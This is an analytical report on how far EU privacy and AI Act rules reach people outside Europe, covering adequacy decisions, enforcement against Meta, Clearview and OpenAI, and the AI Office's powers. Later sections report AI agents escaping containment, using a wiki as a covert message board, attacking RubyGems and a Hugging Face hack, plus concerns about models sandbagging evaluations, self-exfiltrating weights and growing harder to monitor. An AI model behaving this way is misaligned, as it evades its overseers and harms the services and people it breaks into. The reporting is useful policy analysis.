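An EU official told Agence Europe that the EU had found problems in Israel's protection of sensitive data and had requested changes (*European Commission announces extension of its adequacy decisions*). According to the Israeli law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, Israel's Ministry of Justice issued new regulations in 2023 to keep the country's adequacy status. The regulations give people stronger rights, such as a broader right to have data deleted, but, unusually, only over certain databases.

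The regulations took effect in stages, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen. They covered data newly arriving from the EEA from August 2023 and older European data from May 2024. Since January 2025 they have also applied to all other data in any database that also holds European data. Everyone in such a database therefore has stronger rights than people in a purely Israeli one, as Dvash (2024) points out in *Overview of Amendment No. 13 to the Israeli Privacy Law*.

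An Israeli hotel chain that keeps all its guest records in one database must now give its Israeli guests the stronger rights, but it could avoid this by moving the records it receives from Europe into a separate one. Whether Israelis benefit therefore depends partly on the differentiation cost, as does a company's decision whether to extend EU rules voluntarily.

A 2024 amendment, in force since August 2025, improved enforcement for all Israelis. It strengthened the regulator's powers and let people claim up to 10,000 shekels (about $2,700) without proving damage for some violations, such as a refusal to let them see or correct their data. Dvash notes that the government first proposed stronger enforcement powers in 2011. The amendment did not include the wider rights, so people in purely Israeli databases still have fewer rights, though they can now enforce them more easily.

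### What changed in Swiss privacy policies

Switzerland, which also has an adequacy decision, brought a revised privacy law into force in September 2023. The law follows the GDPR closely. In *Automated Boilerplate*, Nenadic and Rodriguez (2025) studied how websites reacted. They collected privacy policies in the last week of August and again in early October, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for seven items in each, including who was responsible for the data, why the site used it, and whether people could have it erased. They first tested the model on 120 policies that people had labelled. It did well on most items but was unreliable at spotting statements about automated decisions.

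One study compared local Swiss sites, Swiss sites with a noticeable EU audience, and sites in neighbouring EU countries that Swiss law was unlikely to cover.

| Websites | Number | Share with a privacy policy, August and October | Average share of the seven items in those policies, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss, local audience | 20,477 | 34.2%, then 40.0% | 61.4%, then 64.9% |
| Swiss, also with an EU audience | 9,093 | 37.1%, then 43.6% | 67.4%, then 70.1% |
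| Neighbouring EU countries | 5,903 | 35.3%, then 36.9% | 76.4%, then 76.3% |

The average barely moved at the EU sites, so the new law probably caused the rise at the Swiss ones. The true effect may be larger, because some sites will have changed their policies before August or after October. But the averages include only sites that had a policy at the time, and nearly 1,200 more local sites had one in October than in August. If the new policies were better than the old ones, the average would have risen even if no site had improved an existing policy.

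Nenadic and Rodriguez call their measure compliance, but four of its seven items are rights that Swiss law does not require a policy to mention. Mentions of two of these rights increased the most at the local sites. The share of policies mentioning a right to move data to another service rose from 46.4% to 53.2%, and the share mentioning a right to complain to a regulator rose from 44.0% to 50.2%. Many site owners evidently used text written with the GDPR in mind.

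Some of that text came from generators, programs that ask the owner a few questions and assemble a policy from ready-made clauses. In October, 18.2% of the policies on local sites named a generator. Only two in five local sites had a policy, so this is about 7% of all local sites. Others may have used a generator without naming it. Across all three groups, policies that named a generator contained 72.7% of the items on average, compared with 67.3% for the rest.

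The results depended heavily on how each generator worked. SwissAnwalt, the most popular, left its optional section on people's rights unticked by default because Swiss law didn't require it. Only 58% of the policies made with SwissAnwalt mentioned the right to see and correct data, compared with almost 100% for its rival Datenschutzpartner. A German generator, eRecht24, used a standard passage that left out the rights to move data and to complain. That passage appeared word for word in 92% of the policies that named eRecht24.

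None of this shows that a Swiss website treated anyone's data differently. Nenadic and Rodriguez did not check whether sites kept to the purposes they stated, and an owner who accepts a generator's default text may have no procedure for answering a request to erase data. The researchers could learn more by counting the outside firms that these sites contacted before and after September 2023, as Peukert and colleagues did for the GDPR. Still, a few of the changes are useful. The share of local policies that named whoever was responsible for the data and gave their contact details rose from 73.0% to 76.9%, and visitors need those details to make a request.

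### How many laws have a working regulator

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one (Greenleaf, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). On average, 3.3 countries a year have joined them since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new laws, which makes sense when so few countries lack one.

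Other counts differ. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, listed 144 countries with data protection and privacy laws (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*). A later edition of its directory lists such laws in 179 of 240 jurisdictions (Simpson, *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*). The increase is too large to come from new laws alone, so the two editions must define their terms differently.

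These figures count laws, and a law can exist for years before anyone can enforce it. Ecuador passed its privacy law in 2021 and Indonesia in 2022, but Simpson lists both among the countries that have only recently created enforcement agencies. The total of 172 is therefore an upper limit on the number of countries where a privacy law protects people. A better count would include only countries whose regulator has staff, opens investigations and collects the fines it imposes.

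The gap between passing a privacy law and enforcing it has been wide in parts of Africa. ObservePoint's *Africa Privacy Resources*, a software company's copy of an IAPP list from 2021 and early 2022, shows no known regulator in Rwanda. Seychelles had passed a data protection act in 2003, but it was still not in force when the list was compiled. The list is too old to show where these countries stand today, and Nigeria set up a data protection bureau just as it was being compiled. A country with a regulator may still enforce its law weakly, as ITIF's example of Kenya's underfunded authority suggests.

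### When copied laws changed what companies did

Some regulators outside Europe have taken on the largest technology companies, with results that their own residents could notice.

In June 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, postponed a plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's regulator intervened. It did not extend the pause to Brazil, where a new privacy policy allowing the same use of people's posts took effect that month. On 2 July Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop, and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed. Meta complied, and the authority lifted the order on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users, make objecting easier, and temporarily exclude under-18s' data.

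Brazilians thus gained a two-month delay and a simpler way to refuse, though Meta could still train on the posts of adults who did not object. The daily fine was trivial for Meta. The order probably worked because Brazil is one of Meta's largest markets and openly defying its regulator would have hurt the company in other ways. Meta was willing to treat Brazilians worse than Europeans, and the difference narrowed only because Brazil had its own law to enforce.

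South Korea's regulator got DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to change its practices. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in the country in February 2025 while the regulator investigated. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. By then DeepSeek had stopped sending users' messages to one of the Chinese companies, and the regulator told it to have the messages already sent there deleted. Downloads resumed on 28 April. The investigation concerned a kind of protection that had once been a special rule for European data, but Korea had tightened its general law on sending data abroad in 2023. The European Commission cites the DeepSeek case, along with fines on Google and Meta, as evidence that the Korean regulator actively enforces the law.

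Nigeria imposed a much larger penalty when its competition and consumer authority fined Meta $220 million in July 2024, after a joint investigation with the data protection agency. The authority complained, among other things, that Meta gave Nigerian WhatsApp users less control over their data than it gave Europeans. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Meta had warned in court papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, but both stayed available. The data protection agency imposed a separate penalty of $32.8 million in February 2025, which Meta challenged and later settled.

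The Nigerian case shows that an African government can punish one of the world's largest companies and win in its own tribunal. It is weaker evidence of a change in practice, because the company can pay the fine without improving how WhatsApp handles Nigerians' data. The competition authority, which is older and more powerful than the privacy regulator, imposed most of the penalty, so a country with a weak privacy regulator may get better results by letting an established agency lead.

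These cases show that a copied law can be enforced, but they all involve famous foreign companies, which attract attention and have money to pay. A regulator could win such a case and still never inspect a local hospital or employer. The cases also suggest that enforcement doesn't depend on the EU's reward, an adequacy decision. Nigeria doesn't have one, and Brazil confronted Meta eighteen months before receiving one. Canada has had one since 2001, but its federal privacy regulator still has no power to fine.

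### No such reward under the AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. If Brazil passed an exact copy of the Act, complying with it would not exempt a Brazilian company from meeting the EU's own requirements before selling hiring software in Germany.

The nearest thing in the AI Act is Article 39, which concerns the outside bodies that check some high-risk systems before sale. If the EU has an agreement with another country, it can authorise testing bodies there to do this work. A Korean laboratory might then be able to approve a Korean medical device for the EU market, which would save the manufacturer time and money. But the laboratory would have to meet the EU's conditions, and Korea would not have to give its own residents any protection from AI. Most makers of hiring or credit software would gain nothing, because they can check their own systems.

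Governments therefore have less reason to copy the AI Act than they had to copy the GDPR, but it is hard to judge how much less. Greenleaf counts 172 countries with privacy laws. Fifteen countries and territories had adequacy decisions in March 2024, and Brazil has since received one. Some of the others may have legislated in the hope of a decision, but many must have had different reasons, such as pressure from their own citizens or the example of their neighbours. Those reasons could also apply to AI.

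The lack of a reward for copying the AI Act could even improve the laws that do pass. Japan, South Korea and Israel wrote rules for European data first, because the EU had asked them to protect Europeans. A government that copies the AI Act faces no such request, so it is more likely to legislate for its own residents. But the EU will not periodically review how the copy works. Its data protection reviews pushed Israel to strengthen its rules and led the Commission to ask South Korea for random checks. With an AI law, a country's own parliament, courts and press would have to apply that pressure.

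## Whether the EU can enforce its rules against foreign AI companies

A lab in San Francisco must follow the AI Act in Europe before it can extend any of the Act's rules to other countries. Bradford's argument assumes that foreign companies will comply because the EU can punish those that refuse. The GDPR provides more than eight years of evidence on how far that assumption holds. Regulators have used it against some of the world's richest companies and against a small American company that ignored them.

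### Large GDPR fines, slowly collected

European regulators had imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper. More than half came from Ireland, whose regulator leads cross-border GDPR cases against Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok because their European headquarters are there. The largest fine was €1.2 billion, against Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It came to about 1% of Meta's yearly turnover, although the law allows up to 4%.

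The Austrian privacy group noyb calculated from regulators' own figures that only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. Regulators did not necessarily ignore the rest, since many were small complaints that a company could settle by, for example, giving someone their data. Still, a company that breaks the rules can expect any single complaint to cost it little.

The big Irish cases have also been slow. On the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish regulator took more than three years to draft a decision, which accepted Meta's main legal argument. Regulators in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish regulator, which fined Meta €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaint. Meta appealed, and in Ireland a company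 does not have to pay a fine until a court confirms it. By January 2026 the Irish regulator had collected about €20 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed.

A 2025 regulation, (EU) 2025/2518, is meant to speed up cross-border cases. The lead regulator will have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more if the case is complex. That would have saved about a year in the Facebook case. But the deadlines apply only from April 2027, and they don't shorten appeals.

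Enforcement was slow, but it eventually changed Meta's practice. In November 2023, after further rulings against it, Meta began asking Europeans to either consent to personalised advertising or pay for a version without advertisements. It did not give Americans that choice. So even when the EU forces a foreign company to change, the company may change only its European service.

### A company with nothing to seize

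Clearview AI, based in New York, copied billions of photographs from websites and built a search engine that police use to identify faces. Regulators in four EU countries fined it, and so did the British regulator, which enforces Britain's version of the GDPR.

| Country | Announced | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
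| France | October 2022 and May 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

Regulators in the EU have fined Clearview nearly €96 million, not counting the extra Dutch penalties. Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there, and its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". No regulator was known to have collected anything by October 2025, when noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. American courts generally do not enforce other governments' fines.

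The British case depended on whether the law covered Clearview. A tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. Two years later a higher tribunal ruled that the British regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back. That ruling helps regulators establish that Clearview broke the law, but they would still have to find a way to make it pay.

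European regulators have had more success with a Clearview customer. In 2021, Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using Clearview. Such pressure may have helped keep the product out of Europe, but Europeans' faces can stay in the database for police elsewhere to search. In the United States, Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois biometric data law in 2022 by agreeing to stop giving most private companies access to its database, a promise an American court could enforce.

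The AI Act now bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. The higher maximum makes no difference if a company doesn't pay its fines. Czerniawski found in a 2024 paper, summarised in AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), that regulators had persistently struggled to enforce the GDPR outside the EU. Czerniawski expected similar trouble with the AI Act because both laws can apply to companies with no presence in Europe.

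Most frontier labs have much more to lose in the EU than Clearview does, because they sell subscriptions to Europeans, serve European businesses and often have offices there. The model developer most like Clearview would be a firm with no European office or revenue that lets anyone download its model. The Commission could order the firm to withdraw the model from the EU, but that would not delete the copies people already have.

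### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy has tried both blocking and fining OpenAI. At the end of March 2023, its privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. The service returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form that Europeans could use to object to OpenAI training on their data.

Three days earlier, OpenAI had given users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the setting came from months of earlier work and was not a response to Italy. The timing suggests that the Italian order may at least have sped up its release, which also improved privacy for users outside Europe.

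The fine took longer and achieved less. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission enforces the duties for general-purpose models itself, through the AI Office, so these cases do not depend on the Irish regulator. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand documents and information, but it must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline. The AI Office may talk to the provider first. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, and demand the access it needs, if the documents are not enough to tell whether a provider has complied or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can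 appoint independent experts to run the tests.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that a structured dialogue normally comes first, and that the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there binding. A lab could therefore become legally bound to improve its security without being fined.

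Article 101 sets the maximum fine for a model provider at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, or giving false or incomplete answers to a request for information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request before fining it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

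Alphabet, which owns Google, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. The maximum fine of 3% would be roughly $12 billion, in line with Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, which puts it at more than €9 billion. The calculation counts all of Alphabet's revenue, most of which comes from advertising. A separate lab with an equally dangerous model and revenue of $10 billion could be fined at most $300 million. The maximum for companies with turnover below €500 million is a fixed €15 million, so a start-up that brings in €100 million could be fined 15% of its revenue.

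Losing access to Europe would be a much bigger threat than a fine to the lab with $10 billion in revenue. If it earned a quarter of its revenue there, a year's exclusion would cost it $2.5 billion, about eight times the maximum fine. But exclusion would also hurt European companies that had built products on the lab's model, and it could bring American tariffs. The Commission therefore has reasons to hesitate, as the lab's managers know.

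### The first four months

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied largely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that in March an official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones hesitated to share information, including the training-content summaries the Act already required. In July Brando Benifei, an EU lawmaker who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that Benifei urged the AI Office to be more active.

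The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it sent the first requests for information on 24 August. Some reports give later dates because they go by when the news came out. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) covered another statement by Virkkunen on 1 September.

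A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published a summary of their training content or had ignored informal questions. It asked only certain developers of the most advanced models about safety. Those questions covered how a lab stops people or AI systems from stealing its model, how much access it gives outside evaluators, what it does with their recommendations, and how it monitors use after release.

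The Commission did not name the companies that received requests or say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking informally with the AI Office, so a lab could apparently delay a formal request by cooperating.

The next test concerned an incident report. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about it, but a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. Without that date, nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can tell whether the company was late. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company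 confirmed it publicly. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines, such as five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to property. It is unclear whether the misuse of a wiki was serious enough for either deadline to apply.

By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The EU had waited months for Anthropic's model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The EU's new powers may have helped, but they cannot fully explain the access. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* records that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to a Mythos model before those powers took effect.

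On 11 September researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May. The same day Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Regnier added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Regnier was restating what Article 93 allows, and the Commission did not announce a case against anyone.

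The Commission formally questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. It had judged the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report of 14 October summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Some of the questions came from the AI Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the companies had to account for every case of a model breaching containment. In November the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

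By early December the Commission had announced no fines and no orders under Article 93. Four months is too short to call this a failure, since the GDPR's large cases took years. But the AI Office has so far shown only that it can make companies answer questions. Those answers are not public, and getting them does not show that the labs changed anything in response.

### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

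If the Commission tries to punish OpenAI or Anthropic, it may have to defend its reading of the Act's exemption for research and testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development. He thinks the law's drafters never imagined such incidents.

A Commission official told Euronews that the EU will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. *Bot Mutiny* reports that the Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. Virkkunen has called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

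The Commission's argument makes sense as policy, since an escaped model can harm people whether or not it was on sale. It is weaker as a reading of the text, which exempts testing before a model reaches the market and does not mention escapes. The exemption would help a lab less if the model was already on sale when it escaped. The Court of Justice might have to decide whether the exemption covers an unreleased model that escapes. If the Commission won, a lab in California would have a legal reason to contain its models securely, because it could not know in advance whether an escaped model would reach a computer in Europe.

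### National authorities for high-risk systems

Authorities in the 27 member states are mainly responsible for enforcing the rules on hiring software, credit scoring and most other high-risk uses. Each country had to appoint its authorities and name a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight had notified the Commission of their contact points, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites.

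Some of the other 19 may have chosen authorities without completing the notification, and others will have caught up since. But a country can name a contact point without hiring anyone who can test software. Article 70 requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, data protection, fundamental rights and product safety. The Commission's early estimate was one to 25 extra people per country, or 27 to 675 across the EU. At the lower end, a national authority would have one extra person to examine systems used in the country's schools, banks, police stations and workplaces.

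The Omnibus gave these authorities more time by delaying the main high-risk duties until December 2027. They will also work under a better procedure than the GDPR's, because no single country leads all the cases against a foreign vendor. If the Dutch authority finds that an American hiring program breaks the rules and takes it off the Dutch market, it informs the Commission and the other countries. If none of them objects within three months, the other countries must restrict the program too. One competent authority could therefore get a program restricted across the EU, but at least one needs enough staff to start a case.

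When a vendor is abroad, national authorities can also act against people and companies in the EU. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative there, and importers and deployers have their own duties. A German employer that uses a hiring program from a vendor in Pune cannot ignore a German regulator the way Clearview ignored several regulators. The employer might press the vendor to fix the program, or it might cancel the contract. Either would protect applicants in Germany, but only a fix could help applicants in India.

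### Checking what companies declare

Regnier's claim that the Act is no longer just rules on paper is fair in one sense for general-purpose models, because labs now have a legal duty to answer the Commission. A false answer can cost a lab 3% of its turnover, which gives managers a reason to find out what happened before they reply. The claim is premature for high-risk systems, because most of the rules do not yet apply to them.

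But the threat of a fine for false answers works only if someone can detect the false answers. The civil society groups whose open letter Uuk summarises want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, including how much computing power they use and how their models score in evaluations. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

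Suppose a lab reports that its model is safe to release because it solved only 10 of 100 hacking tasks. The AI Office could find the report consistent, but to check the claim it would have to run the model itself, perhaps with better tools and more attempts per task. It might then find that the model solves 40. Article 92 allows this, but the AI Office also needs engineers, computers and enough access to the model, and it has to finish before a newer model makes the result irrelevant.

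The AI Office has some of what it needs to enforce the rules. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) says the Scientific Panel adds 60 independent experts, though they serve as advisers. Mätzler reports that there are also channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on a model. Whistleblowers could be especially useful, since an employee may know about a failed test that a lab left out of its report.

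The letter is right that answers from providers cannot substitute for independent checks. The Commission already has most of the powers requested in the letter, so the obstacles are staff, money and political will more than law. The tests by ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, are a start, but testing hacking ability will not show whether a lab's account of its own incidents is complete. To check that, the AI Office would need to compare the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic with the labs' internal records and with evidence from the organisations that their models broke into.

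## Whether safety work on frontier models can be limited to Europe

Even if a lab does all the safety work that EU law requires and the AI Office confirms it, American users benefit only if that work also reaches the American version of the model. Much of it should, because labs usually train one model and sell it everywhere, but they could easily limit some of it to Europe.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the detailed duties and applies only to systemic-risk models.

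| Duty | Does the work reach users everywhere? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, each company has one | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Identifying risks | Mostly | Little beyond the summaries |
| Evaluating the model | Yes | Whatever the company or its testers publish |
| Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | The analysis does, but a lab could withhold a model from Europe alone | The criteria, if the company publishes them |
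| Safeguards | Yes if they are trained into the model; filters and access rules can vary by country | Anyone can test the released model |
| Security | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Model report | No, a lab needs one only for models it offers in the EU | A summary, on the same condition as for the framework |
| Outside evaluation | Yes | Whatever the evaluators publish |
| Incident reports | The report goes to EU authorities, but a repair may reach everyone | Whatever the company discloses |

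### Testing a model and deciding on its release

A signatory's framework explains how it assesses risks, which levels of capability call for stronger safeguards, and who is responsible. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval.

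For each model, the company must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. Most of the four hardly depend on where the user lives. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can do so in any country. Manipulation is a partial exception, since a lab might study campaigns aimed at European voters but not at Nigerian voters. The Act also defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, so a danger confined to another continent could fall outside the definition.

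In these evaluations, testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a real attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The lab pays for these evaluations once per model, and the results hold wherever it sells the model.

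The lab then compares the results with risk levels it has defined itself, leaving a safety margin. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model. But the Act's duties cover models offered in the EU, so a lab could probably keep a model it considered too dangerous out of Europe and still sell it in the United States. That would be awkward for the lab, because it would have recorded in its own files that the risk was unacceptable while Americans were using the model.

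### Safeguards, security and reports

A lab that removes dangerous material from the training data, or trains the model to refuse certain requests, changes the model for everyone. But it can switch on a filter for users in Europe alone, and it has a reason to, because the filter uses computing power for every message.

For the worst risks, though, a filter that applied only to users in Europe would make little sense, because an attacker in Ohio could use the unfiltered version against a hospital in Hamburg. The Code's definition of a model also covers all the versions that together create the risk, including widely used versions and those with few safeguards. A lab could hardly call the risk acceptable in Europe while selling an unfiltered version elsewhere. This reasoning is weaker for a safeguard that stops a chatbot from manipulating its user, because that safeguard mainly protects the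 user.

Security is the hardest duty to confine to Europe. The lab must protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from insiders, the model copying itself out, and outside groups. The chapter describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The required measures include encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy and checking the backgrounds of staff with access to the weights. Weights stolen from a data centre in Texas are the same as those used to serve Europeans, so protecting only the European copies would not secure the model. Outsiders can rarely tell how good the protection is, because publishing the details would help thieves.

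The model report is easier to limit to Europe. It must contain the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five random samples from each, the reasons for release, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The company normally sends it to the AI Office by the day of the European release, and may redact it only where national security law requires. A company must usually send an update at least every six months for its most capable models.

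Before release, independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier approved one or the lab has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the lab must give some outside evaluators free access, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These post-release rules give people outside Europe their best chance of learning about a fault, because a regulator in Brazil, for example, can also read the published findings.

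The incident rules also require companies to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten. They must submit a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. If a company responds by retraining the model, users outside Europe get the fix too.

### Who has signed

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French lab Mistral. Many of the others, such as Fastweb and LINAGORA, are much smaller, and the Code's safety chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models. xAI signed that chapter but not the ones on transparency and copyright.

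Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, is on the list of signatories, though a company's absence doesn't mean that it publicly refused.

A company that has not signed must still obey Article 55 if it offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, but it has to show compliance some other way. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta said in October that its Muse Wonder model matched ChatGPT and Claude, it had not announced whether it would publish the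 weights.

### Keeping models out of Europe

A lab can avoid the duties by not offering a model in the EU, or postpone them by launching elsewhere first. Companies were already withholding and delaying products in the EU before the duties for general-purpose models applied. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the US in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025. Apple held back AI features from European iPhones in 2024, citing the EU's competition rules for platforms.

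Some licences exclude Europe as well. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use the models that could read images, although Europeans could use products that other companies built with them. Meta repeated the restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea.

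The duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, so they cannot have been the immediate reason for these decisions, though companies may have anticipated them. Privacy law was often the more pressing concern. Later, Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced in December that the company's AI agent was "Now in the EU". The wording implies an earlier launch elsewhere, but companies may also stagger launches for commercial reasons.

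A late European launch weakens the Act's influence but does not end it. Americans might use a model for three months before the lab finishes its European report, so they would face any danger first. If the report then leads to a fix, they will probably get that too. If a lab never offers the model in Europe, it has no EU duties that could benefit anyone.

A licence that excludes the EU does not stop Europeans from downloading the weights. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product for sale there, that company counts as the model's provider. A small German software firm could therefore become responsible for evaluating a Chinese frontier model that it would have little ability to fix.

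### What the labs were doing before the Code

Most of the Code's main ideas came from the industry's own policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

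*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) compares the Code's third draft with what leading companies already did or promised. For most of the safety measures, it finds relevant passages in documents from at least five companies. A relevant passage doesn't prove that a company fully met the measure or did what the passage promised. But the overlap makes it hard to credit the EU with a test or safeguard just because the Code requires it.

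Changes since August 2025 are better evidence, but few of them can be traced to the EU. The one most clearly linked to it is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which OpenAI describes as the public summary that the Code calls for. Yet OpenAI writes that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing severe risks and goes beyond legal requirements.

Harmful manipulation is the area where EU rules are most likely to have changed the content of safety work. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, saying it would address the problem through other policies. Thirteen months later, manipulation was one of the four categories in its new framework. The EU is the likely cause, because the Code requires companies to assess manipulation, while California's law concerns other kinds of catastrophe. Google DeepMind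 added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, weeks after Google signed the Code. Google credited its own research, which may be true, since it had studied manipulation for some time.

The timing is suggestive at xAI too. The company had promised to finalize its draft safety framework by May 2025 but missed the deadline. It published the final version that August, when the EU duties took effect, but by then it was also under public pressure over the delay.

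Other explanations are hard to rule out. According to a Thomson Reuters Foundation report cited in Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI aligned themselves with parts of the Code to keep access to the European market. Market access may explain why they signed, but it doesn't show what they changed. Laws in California and New York push in a similar direction, as does a voluntary American pact described in Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

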